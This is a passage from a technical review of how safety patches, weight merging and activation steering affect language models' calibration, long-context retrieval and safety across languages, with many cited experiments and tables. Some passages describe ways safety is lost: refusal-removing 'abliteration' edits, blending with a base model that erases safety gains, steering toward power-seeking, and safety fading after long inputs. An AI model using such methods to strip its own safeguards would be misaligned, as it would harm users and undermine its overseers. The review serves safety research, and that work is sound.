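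Other groups have found the same pattern with different models and questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but also ECE by 0.13. Calibration also got worse in all six pairs when they asked the models to state their confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that ECE on factual questions rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors on 22,267 questions, and post-training multiplied that number.

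The prompt's format also affects calibration. Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Using the template added another 0.03 to the average ECE in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. Comparing a model before and after a patch is therefore fair only if both tests use the same template.

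The overconfidence may come mostly from one part of instruction tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes it to preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people prefer. One explanation, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take from earlier research, is that the reward models used in some of this training give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If preference training is the main cause, the risk from a safety vector depends on which training produced it. A vector made by subtracting a base model from its instruction-tuned version contains the overconfidence along with the safety. RESTA's vector comes from a short round of training on harmful answers, so it may contain much less overconfidence.

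### Blending a model with its base

Hu and colleagues then blended each instruction-tuned model with its base, at strengths from λ = 0 (the base model) to λ = 1 (the instruction-tuned model). They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but a plain average gave almost the same results. In a separate experiment with Gemma-3-12B, they went beyond the instruction-tuned model by adding more than the whole task vector to the base:

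| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |
| 1.1 | 38.4% | 0.548 | 75.4% | not tested |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 58.8% | not tested |
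| 2 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 10.4% | not tested |

An equal blend halved the ECE and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that developers don't have to choose between accuracy and calibration. However, their full results show that blending also weakened instruction following, by amounts that varied greatly between models. In Gemma-3-27B, a plain average at λ = 0.8 reduced ECE from 0.478 to 0.314 and lowered the IFEval score by only 3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the weights just one tenth of the way back to the base model cut the IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%.

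Blending also reduced safety as measured by ToxiGen, a test based on hateful and harmless statements about social groups, where a higher score is safer. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma-3-12B blend recovered 20% of the calibration lost in instruction tuning but lost 65% of the improvement in the ToxiGen score. The Qwen2.5-7B blend recovered 45% of the lost calibration but lost all of the safety improvement. It scored 58.1, compared with 60.3 for the base model and 82.8 for the instruction-tuned one. Calibration improved gradually, but most of the safety improvement was lost in the first step.

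ToxiGen is a narrow measure of safety. It could not distinguish the Gemma blends up to λ = 0.5, which all scored 43.2 or 43.3, and it does not test whether the blends still refused dangerous requests. But the result suggests that mixing some of the base model into a patched model to repair its calibration could undo the patch.

Blending also can't restore calibration that the base model never had. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) applied blending to models that had trained on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was right. For Llama-3-8B, ECE was 0.496 in the base model, 0.494 after training and 0.492 after blending. For Qwen-3-4B, training raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273, and blending lowered it only to 0.240.

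### Going beyond the aligned model

Some patches deliberately go past λ = 1. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) takes a model θ₁ with preference training and a less aligned version θ₀, and continues in the same direction:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

This is the point λ = 1 + α on the line from θ₀ to θ₁. RESTA can also overshoot by adding more safety than the model has lost.

In the Gemma-3-12B experiment, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell at every step above λ = 1, and ECE rose at almost every step. By λ = 2, the model was close to guessing on MMLU-Pro and solved under 1% of hard mathematics problems, down from 56% at λ = 1. The model became more overconfident, as Hu and colleagues say, in that the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew. Its confidence probably fell too, but more slowly than its accuracy. Average confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and that sum fell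 from 93% at λ = 1 to 79% at λ = 2.

This result suggests that a patch which extrapolates along an alignment direction could harm both accuracy and calibration, but the experiment did not test such a patch directly. Its vector captures all of instruction tuning, including the chat format, answer style and the ability to follow instructions. A safety vector is probably much shorter, so multiplying it by 1.5 would disturb the model less. Even with the full vector, λ = 1.1 lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by only 1.5 points and raised ECE by 0.015. The experiment covered only one model.

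### Less varied answers

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer gives that answer nearly every time. Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't reveal this loss of variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on one attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, the first model solves 99.9% of them at least once, and the second still solves 50%.

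*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) describes this kind of change in models fine-tuned to reason. As training went on, the models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the share of problems they solved at least once in several attempts fell quickly. Averaging the final weights with weights from early in training almost completely reversed the fall and also improved first-attempt results. Sampling answers more randomly did not achieve the same improvement.

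Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit outside mathematics. On open-ended prompts, some blends of Gemma-3-12B gave answers that were both useful and varied, whereas the instruction-tuned model repeated itself. Blending also helped on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give to a question. The best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the base. These experiments show that blending whole models can restore variety, but they didn't test whether adding a safety vector reduces it.

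### Calibrated models can be harder to merge

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) report in *DisTaC* that good calibration can be a disadvantage when models are merged. They fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers on eight tasks, with and without label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence. The separate classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 89.8% with smoothing and 89.9% without. After the team merged the eight smaller classifiers by task arithmetic, average accuracy was 51.0% with smoothing and 70.4% without.

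A plausible reason is that a less confident classifier scores the right label above the others by a smaller margin, so a smaller disturbance from the other task vectors can change its answer. Yoshida and colleagues therefore recommend making the models overconfident before merging them and calibrating the merged model afterwards. Their method increases confidence by briefly training each model on its earlier predictions. In the same experiment, it raised the merged model's accuracy from 51.0% to 63.6%.

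This need not contradict the finding that blending a model with its well-calibrated base model can be more accurate than using either alone. Those blends combine a model with its own starting point, while the classifiers had to combine eight different skills. Merging a safety model with a reasoning model is more like combining the classifiers' skills. But image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models that write free text.

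### What is known about safety patches and steering

No one appears to have published a model's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after adding a safety vector. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests a small weight patch on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, which cover harmful requests, misuse in hacking, over-refusal, knowledge and reasoning, but not calibration. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a test suite that measures 15 properties of steering methods. It includes TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but no measure of confidence.

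The clearest evidence that weight edits can harm calibration without lowering a benchmark score comes from edits that change facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*, used LoRA to make 1,000 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one after another. The model's MMLU score was 62.75% both before and after. Anand then gave the model documents that agreed or conflicted with what it remembered about 174 other facts, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the share that were wrong rose from 21.7% before the edits to 34.2% after.

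Anand's main measure is the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on of the decisions, averaged over the whole range. It rose by 0.107 after the edits but by only 0.005 after random changes of the same size, so the direction of the edits mattered. The edits also harmed the model more generally, tripling its perplexity. However, random changes severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37% raised the measure by less (0.088), so a general loss of ability can't easily explain the result.

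This kind of damage is harder to repair than overconfidence. The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant. If two options score 2.2 and 0, the model is 90% confident in the first. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 75% without changing the choice. This can correct confidence that is too high overall, but it can't help when the model is no longer more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A thousand separate edits are very different from one safety patch, but the experiment shows that a weight change can make a model's confidence less reliable without affecting its MMLU score.

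The closest experiment to a safety patch tested the opposite change, a weight edit that makes models refuse less. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with versions that had been edited in this way. The models made 21,600 predictions about share prices, a task that none of them refused. Average stated confidence fell by 0.8 percentage points in the edited Gemma model and rose by 10.9 points in the edited Qwen model. Words expressing uncertainty became rarer in both, falling from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Changing how readily a model refuses can therefore also change its stated confidence on unrelated tasks, in a direction that depends on the model. The study did not measure calibration, and the models' predictions were little better than chance.

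Steering can also change how openly a model expresses doubt. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards dozens of behaviors and had another model score the answers. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it express more uncertainty in its answers, but steering it towards expressing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. The scores are based on the wording of the answers, so they don't show whether the doubts were justified.

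The existing ECE results for steering come from attempts to improve calibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that steering against a direction linked to overconfidence lowered ECE, but beyond a moderate steering strength the benefit usually levelled off or shrank. A method in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates from a model's activations how likely the model is to answer correctly, then steers its stated confidence towards that estimate, which reduced ECE by a factor of four to seven. Confidence therefore responds to changes along particular directions in the activations, and a safety patch that shifts the activations along one of them would also improve or worsen calibration.

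## Long contexts

Many uses of a language model depend on finding a fact in a long input, such as a clause in a contract or a function in a large program. The headline benchmarks use short prompts, so they can't show whether a patched or steered model has got worse at this. Two studies from 2026 tested steered models on long inputs, and their results seem to conflict. In one, accuracy on a simple retrieval task with 16,000 tokens fell from 98% to 73% or less under ordinary steering. In the other, scores on questions with up to 32,000 tokens barely changed. Neither study tested a safety patch at these lengths.

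### How steering can move attention

A language model finds information in its input through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and for each new token a head does the following:

1. It computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector kⱼ for every token so far.
2. It scores each token by how well its key matches the query: sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d', where d' is the number of entries in each vector.
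3. It converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ), where the sum runs over all the tokens.
4. It combines information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query steering, which adds a fixed vector r to every query at strength α (they write it as λ). The score of token j becomes

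sⱼ' = (q + αr)·kⱼ / √d' = sⱼ + α r·kⱼ / √d'

If r·kⱼ is the same for every token, all the scores rise equally and the attention weights stay the same. Otherwise, attention shifts towards the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with r. Because r does not depend on the query, attention can shift away from the relevant tokens. Luo and colleagues call this attention rerouting.

Suppose a head's task is to find a price in a text of three tokens. The price has a score of 3, and the two filler words each have a score of 1. Let α = 2 and d' = 4, so that the added term is r·kⱼ.

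| Steering | r·k for the three tokens | New scores | Attention on the price | Attention on each filler word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3, 1, 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Same shift for all | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2 | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Shift for filler only | 0, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 57.6% | 21.2% |

In the last row, the price's own score has not changed, but it has lost more than a quarter of its attention.

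The same shift can do more harm in a longer input, because attention is divided among more irrelevant tokens. Suppose the needed token has a score of 10 and all the others have 0. If steering cuts that lead to 8, the needed token's share of attention falls from 96% to 75% when there are 1,000 other tokens, and from 58% to 16% when there are 16,000. Scores in real models vary much more, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect damage that tests on short prompts don't reveal.

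Luo and colleagues measured how steering reroutes attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. When the team steered the model towards power-seeking at a strength of 4, these tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

At a steering strength of 5, accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 75% to 53%, and 11 of the 100 answers wrongly said that the problem lacked necessary information. One problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the steered model replied that it could not work out the total because the cost of the pizza was missing.

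### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

Preventing all rerouting would make query steering useless, because it works only by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, is more selective:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and record which tokens each head attends to most.
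2. Find the main directions in which the keys of those tokens differ from the keys of the rest.
3. Remove these directions from r, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb attention most.

With SKOP, the share of cases in which important tokens lost at least 10 points of attention fell from 31% to 10%. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy was 70% and only one answer included a false claim that information was missing, although the answers were almost as power-seeking as before.

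A control experiment suggests that the direction of the vector matters more than its length. The team steered the model towards truthful answers and measured its average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K, which was 72.9% without steering and 62.6% with SKOP. Ordinary vectors, shortened in the same heads to match the length of SKOP's, had the same effect on truthfulness but cut accuracy to 36.4%. As with the filtered safety vector in *LSSF*, much of the damage came from a part of the change that contributed little to the intended effect. Accuracy still fell by 10 points with SKOP, so filtering did not completely separate the damage from the intended effect.

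### Retrieval from longer inputs

Luo and colleagues tested long inputs with RULER, a benchmark that includes "needle in a haystack" tasks. In these tasks, the model reads a long stretch of irrelevant text with a piece of information hidden in it, and is then asked for that information. The researchers used the simplest version, with a single needle.

They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to put its answers in quotation marks, using the average difference between its activations with and without an instruction to do so. They compared query steering and SKOP with attention-input steering, which adds a vector one step earlier, to the activations from which a head computes its queries and keys. The table gives retrieval accuracy in percent:

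| Input length (tokens) | No steering | Query steering | Attention-input steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 91.2 | 99.5 |
| 4,000 | 99.8 | 89.1 | 79.9 | 95.0 |
| 8,000 | 98.3 | 81.7 | 68.2 | 92.1 |
| 16,000 | 97.8 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 88.2 |

At 1,000 tokens, no method lowered retrieval scores by more than 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only short inputs would have concluded that steering left retrieval intact. At 16,000 tokens, query steering lowered scores by 25.2 points and attention-input steering lowered them by 42.1. SKOP reduced the loss to 9.6 points.

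The quotation marks probably did not cause the errors. At 1,000 tokens, the steered models added them to 85–90% of their answers and still retrieved almost every needle. Attention rerouting is a more likely cause, and SKOP's better results support this explanation, but the team measured attention only on much shorter prompts. The experiment also covered only one model and one harmless formatting habit, so it doesn't show how much steering towards refusal would impair retrieval.

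### How strong the steering was

The same study found severe losses on short prompts too, which suggests that its steering was unusually strong. Luo and colleagues steered the model towards four behaviors, including power-seeking and truthfulness, and chose the strength that changed each behavior most, without regard to side effects. They then averaged the results on ability tests over the four behaviors. CAA (contrastive activation addition), a standard method that adds a vector to the residual stream, did great damage:

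| Test | No steering | CAA | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.2 | 14.0 | 66.6 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 26.2 | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 66.3 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.5 | 27.5 | 65.2 |

The CAA scores on the last two tests are close to chance. A developer who checked any headline benchmark would have rejected these settings. Raj's steered models, which were allowed to lose at most 3 points on such benchmarks, lost about 10 points on GSM8K on average, compared with 61 points here. The RULER losses are harder to dismiss because they appeared in a model that had passed the same test at 1,000 tokens.

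### A benchmark on which steering changed little

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) also tested long inputs in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of how steering for one safety behavior affects others. They used 180 multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2, each with up to 32,000 tokens of text. They steered four models with five methods, aiming to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, and in two of the models also to improve moral judgment. In total, they tested 110 combinations of model, method and goal.

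| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Range when steered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1% | 20.0–32.2% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.1% | 22.8–27.8% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6% | 27.8–34.4% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1% | 32.8–39.4% | +0.1 points |

The largest changes were a gain and a loss of 6.1 points, both in the Llama model. Each is a difference of 11 questions out of 180, which could easily be chance. If steering changes the outcome on 36 questions and is equally likely to help or hurt on each, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points.

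Llama-3.1-8B also scored close to chance before steering. It answered 47 questions correctly, and random choice among four options would average 45. Its results therefore provide almost no evidence that steering is safe for long inputs, which matters because this is the model that lost so much accuracy on RULER. The smallest Qwen model also scored close to chance before steering, so its results have the same limitation.

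Qwen2.5-7B is more informative because it scored 11 points above chance. Query steering lowered the Llama model's RULER score by roughly a quarter. If Qwen2.5-7B lost the same proportion of its margin above chance, its score would fall by only 3 points, or about five questions, which a single comparison could not detect. But the average change over 30 combinations was slightly positive, so most of the methods are unlikely to have caused a loss of that size.

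Differences in strength probably explain part of the disagreement. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, where 0 means the probabilities are identical. Steering also changed scores on short reasoning tests by less than 2 points on average, so the LongBench v2 scores may have been stable because the steering was mild. Some of these settings were still strong enough to remove many of the models' refusals.

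This filter would almost certainly have rejected the steering in the RULER experiment, because the steered model started most of its answers with a quotation mark, which greatly changed the probabilities for the first token. That change is unrelated to retrieval. The filter uses short instructions, so a vector that changed the first token less could pass it and still disrupt attention in long inputs.

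Side effects also depend on where each method acts. Luo and colleagues applied CAA at every layer, whereas Siu and colleagues applied it at one layer and only to the tokens after the user's instruction. Two papers can therefore report very different side effects for a method with the same name. But the number of layers can't fully explain the differences, because one method in *SteeringSafety* removes a direction at every layer without measurably harming Qwen2.5-7B.

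Siu and colleagues suggest that their steering directions are less relevant to long texts. This makes sense for methods that remove a direction, since removing something barely present changes little. It is less convincing for methods that add a vector, because they add the same amount whatever the text contains.

The tasks also differ. On LongBench v2, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model only had to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. On RULER, it had to write out the hidden information, and a small loss of attention to a few tokens could make the answer wrong. A model might still understand a long document in general but no longer be able to quote a number from it.

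These explanations are compatible, and the existing results aren't enough to tell them apart. Running RULER on steered models that pass the filter would test them directly. Few other steering studies help, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists long-context generation among the settings it did not test.

### What is known about weight patches

No one appears to have published RULER, LongBench or similar scores for a model before and after a safety patch. The formula for attention does show that a patch could cause rerouting. Let xᵢ be the activations at the current token and xⱼ those at an earlier one. If a patch of strength λ adds λΔ_q to the matrix that produces queries and λΔ_k to the matrix that produces keys, the score of token j changes by

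λ [(Δ_q xᵢ)·kⱼ + qᵢ·(Δ_k xⱼ)] / √d'

plus a smaller term in λ² when λ is small. The first part works like query steering, except that the added vector depends on the current token. The second part comes from the change in the keys. Luo and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every key has no effect on attention, because it shifts all the scores equally. A weight patch changes each key by a different amount, so its effect does not cancel in this way. Whether the result is harmful depends on the patch, and some patches may even improve retrieval.

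Luo and colleagues also trained LoRA updates to the query and key matrices to produce their four behaviors. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.2% to 29.0%, and the IFBench score from 26.2% to 16.8%. In a separate experiment on truthfulness, the losses grew as they added training examples. This confirms that changing these matrices can seriously harm a model's abilities. However, two of the behaviors were power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and the team tested the LoRA models only on short prompts.

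Developers of full models report that training on short examples can weaken long-context ability. Cohere found that post-training generally had this effect on its models and that the loss was hard to reverse. Its engineers therefore started every specialist model from one that could already handle long inputs. They also found that merging a specialist with its original base model could recover much of the lost ability. Cohere tested the finished Command A on RULER but gives no separate result for the safety specialist or for its effect on the merged model.

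Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar repair in a model with 3 billion weights. RULER scores had fallen after training for reasoning and human preferences, and the preference examples were at most 24,000 tokens long. The team averaged several versions of the preference-trained model and merged the result with an earlier version that was good at long contexts:

θ_merged = 0.9 θ_preference + 0.1 θ_long

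The merge restored the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so a change of one tenth in the weights can make a large difference to long-context ability. It can also harm other abilities. The Llama model's IFEval score nearly halved when Hu and colleagues moved it a tenth of the way back to its base. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 kept its performance on a wide range of tasks, but not whether the merge affected refusals.

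In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested merges of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one built for inputs of 32,000 tokens and the other for a million. Simple retrieval tasks were too easy to distinguish the merges, so the team used harder tasks at 32,000 tokens, such as answering questions and tracking values.

| Share of the million-token model | Long-context score | MATH-500 |
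|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 79.1 | 74.6 |
| 70% | 79.5 | 72.8 |
| 100% | 77.7 | 72.2 |

Both merged models scored slightly higher on long contexts than either parent model, so averaging weights does not necessarily damage this ability. But the parents were closely related and almost equally good, and Yang and colleagues chose proportions that kept the model's basic abilities largely unchanged. Merging in a safety model trained only on short refusals would be a harder test.

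The merging results suggest that a safety patch's effect depends on where its weights come from. Merging a fine-tuned model with an aligned original that handles long inputs well could restore some long-context ability along with safety. A safety vector learned from short questions and answers could weaken that ability, because nothing in that training rewards the model for using information from much earlier in the input. Neither prediction has been tested.

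Long inputs may also make safety patches less effective. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on long-context tasks and found that most responded safely less than 55% of the time. In the RULER experiment, 88.5% of answers under query steering contained quotation marks at 1,000 tokens, but only 36.4% did at 16,000. If a safety patch weakens in the same way, a model could refuse a harmful request in a short prompt but comply when the same request follows a long document.

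## Languages other than English

Most safety data is in English, including most of the examples behind safety patches. A patch built from English examples may not make a model safer when the user writes in, say, Bengali. It may also make the model worse at reading and reasoning in Bengali, and either problem can occur without the other.

### Whether English safety carries over

The most direct evidence comes from a control experiment by Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 English safety examples. This is equivalent to adding a safety vector at full strength. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. On the English prompts, unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 0.6% in Llama and from 21.9% to 1.9% in Qwen3. The table shows the share of unsafe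 answers in four other languages, as judged by a model called Qwen3Guard:

| Language | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36.1% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| Bengali | 36.6% | 16.6% | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 10.3% | 27.2% | 31.4% |
| Telugu | 42.8% | 24.9% | 33.5% | 34.3% |

In Llama, English safety carried over to all four languages. In Qwen3, it helped in Korean and slightly in Bengali, but not in Swahili or Telugu.

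The Swahili figures are the least certain. When people labelled 50 answers in each language, the Qwen3Guard judge agreed with them on every Korean answer but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. A second judge, based on Gemma 3, agreed on 88% and 64%. The two judges rated 14.7% and 55.9% of the original Llama model's Swahili answers as unsafe. The human labels are also imperfect, because the annotators read Korean translations of the answers.

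Safety gains from other weight edits also transfer between languages to some extent. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that a small edit derived from English prompts made models safer on Arabic prompts, and that an edit derived from Arabic prompts helped in English. *One Anchor for All* (2026), which studied models that process images as well as text, reports that training only a set of shared "safety neurons" on English data improved safety in languages not used in training.

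Measurements of activations are less encouraging. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared the refusal direction in English with those in languages with little digital text. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was generally near zero or negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 0.46. In Mistral and Qwen2.5, the similarity between Swahili and English was slightly negative. This fits Shin and Hwang's Swahili results, although they used a newer Qwen model.

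### Aiming a patch at other languages

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, designed a patch for languages to which a model's safety in English does not carry over well. They first tried steering the model by amplifying the neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful English prompts than to harmless ones. This reduced harmful answers in other languages, but much more in some than in others. Low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, shared fewer of these safety neurons with English.

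Sparse weight editing instead changes the weights that feed the safety neurons:

1. Translate harmful and harmless English prompts into the target languages.
2. Record the inputs to the safety neurons for each prompt.
3. Find a weight change that makes a harmful prompt in another language activate these neurons as its English version does, while leaving their response to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

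For each layer, the method chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

‖X_harm Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + μ‖Δ‖²

Here X_harm and X_safe hold the layer's inputs for harmful and harmless prompts, D is the gap between the English activations and the current ones, and γ and μ weight the last two terms. Limiting the rank of Δ keeps the change simple, and a formula gives the solution without training. The middle term protects other abilities, but only for inputs that resemble the harmless samples.

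The patch therefore uses English as its target but also needs prompts in the other languages. Liang and colleagues tested it on seven Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, using 313 new harmful questions in each of eight languages. Unsafe answers fell in 54 of the 56 combinations of model and language. These are the counts for two of the models:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
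|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Chinese | 61 | 27 | 12 | 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 4 | 21 | 6 |
| Japanese | 149 | 81 | 39 | 9 |
| Thai | 69 | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 38 | 21 | 6 |
| Bengali | 179 | 144 | 98 | 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 48 | 24 |

The two exceptions were the Hebrew results of the two Llama models. The weight edit may not be the cause, since a training method called MPO raised the smaller Llama model's count of unsafe Hebrew answers even further, to 135. Answers in Bengali became safer but remained far less safe than those in English. Qwen2.5-7B gave six times as many unsafe answers in Bengali as in English before the patch, and 20 times as many after it.

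In their main experiment, Shin and Hwang fine-tuned copies of Llama and Qwen3 on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in a single language, which made some of them much less safe. In Korean, for example, Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.0% to 40.1%. To repair these language experts, the researchers combined each one with the English safety model layer by layer. For each layer, their method compares how much of each model's total weight change falls in that layer. It takes the layer from whichever model has a clearly larger share, or averages the two layers if neither does. A module-wise version makes the same choice separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

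The table gives the average share of unsafe answers over the four languages, again according to Qwen3Guard:

| Method | Llama | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language expert, no patch | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| TIES | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| DARE | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Swapping a fixed set of layers | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Layer-wise swapping | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Module-wise swapping | 19.3% | 21.8% |

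Swapping beat the three standard merging methods on average, but not in every language. In Llama, TIES was the safest merge in Bengali and Swahili. In Qwen3, nearly all the improvement from layer-wise swapping came from Korean and Telugu, and the share of unsafe answers in Swahili rose from 27.9% to 29.9%.

### Whether the patches harm ability

Liang and colleagues measured ability with MGSM, a translated set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a multilingual version of MMLU. Most scores barely changed. The largest losses were 2.5 points on MGSM, in the smallest Qwen model, and 2.3 points on multilingual MMLU, in Qwen2.5-3B. The smallest Qwen model had scored only 7.75% on MGSM before the patch, so it lost about a third of its correct answers. The paper gives only averages over languages, so the effect on individual languages, such as Bengali or Hebrew, is unknown.

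One of their control experiments shows how easily a test can miss damage. The patch for Llama-3.2-1B normally uses two sets of sample data. Leaving one out hardly changed safety, but cut the MGSM score to 11.02%, compared with 18.58% for the original model. The multilingual MMLU score fell only from 26.54% to 26.02%, but the original score was already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

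Shin and Hwang report ability separately for each language, which is more useful. Layer-wise swapping raised the language experts' average MGSM score from 48.8% to 50.2% in Llama and from 53.8% to 55.4% in Qwen3. Reading comprehension, measured by Belebele, stayed about the same on average. (The paper's table gives the original Llama model's Belebele average as 50.1%, but its four scores average 55.1%, so the merges' apparent gain over that model is about five points too large.) Bengali scores on multilingual MMLU ranged from 17% to 29%, which is near or below the level of guessing, so they reveal little.

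Neither study tested instruction following, open-ended writing or over-refusal in these languages.

### Why averages hide harm to some languages

An average score across languages can hide a large loss in one of them, because each language has little weight when there are many, and a language with a low starting score has few points to lose. Suppose a model scores 60% in seven languages and 20% in an eighth. If a patch raises the first seven scores to 61% and cuts the eighth to 10%, the average falls only from 55.0% to 54.6%, but speakers of the eighth language get half as many correct answers as before.

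Something similar happened when Shin and Hwang trained Qwen3 on English safety examples:

| Language | MGSM before | MGSM after |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| Bengali | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| Swahili | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Telugu | 29.6% | 36.0% |
| Average | 52.8% | 54.2% |

After safety training in English, Qwen3's average score rose by 1.4 points, but its Swahili score fell by 8.4 points, or 21 of the 250 questions. Chance may have exaggerated this fall, because it is the largest on any of the ability tests after that training. The training also failed to make Qwen3 safer in Swahili, so the model did worse in that language for no visible benefit.

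### How merge strength trades one language for another

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, show how the choice of λ can favor one language over another. They trained Google's Gemma-3 further on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and merged the result with the general instruction-tuned model, with λ as the share of the Chichewa model. This merge added a language and was not a safety patch. In the version with 4 billion weights, the average Chichewa score rose from 36.91 at λ = 0 to a peak of 51.73 at λ = 0.7. The English score peaked at 66.38 at λ = 0.3, the value a developer who checked only English would have chosen, and then declined. Zamir and colleagues chose λ = 0.6, which gave the best average of the two languages. The Chichewa score was then 50.89 and the English score about 65.3, each about a point below its peak.

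Specialising the model in Chichewa also reduced its ability in many other languages, but the merge restored nearly all of that ability and much of the lost safety. On ToxiGen, where higher is safer, the general model scored 81.5, the Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. However, Zamir and colleagues ran their safety tests only in English, and they warn that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

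### Steering across languages

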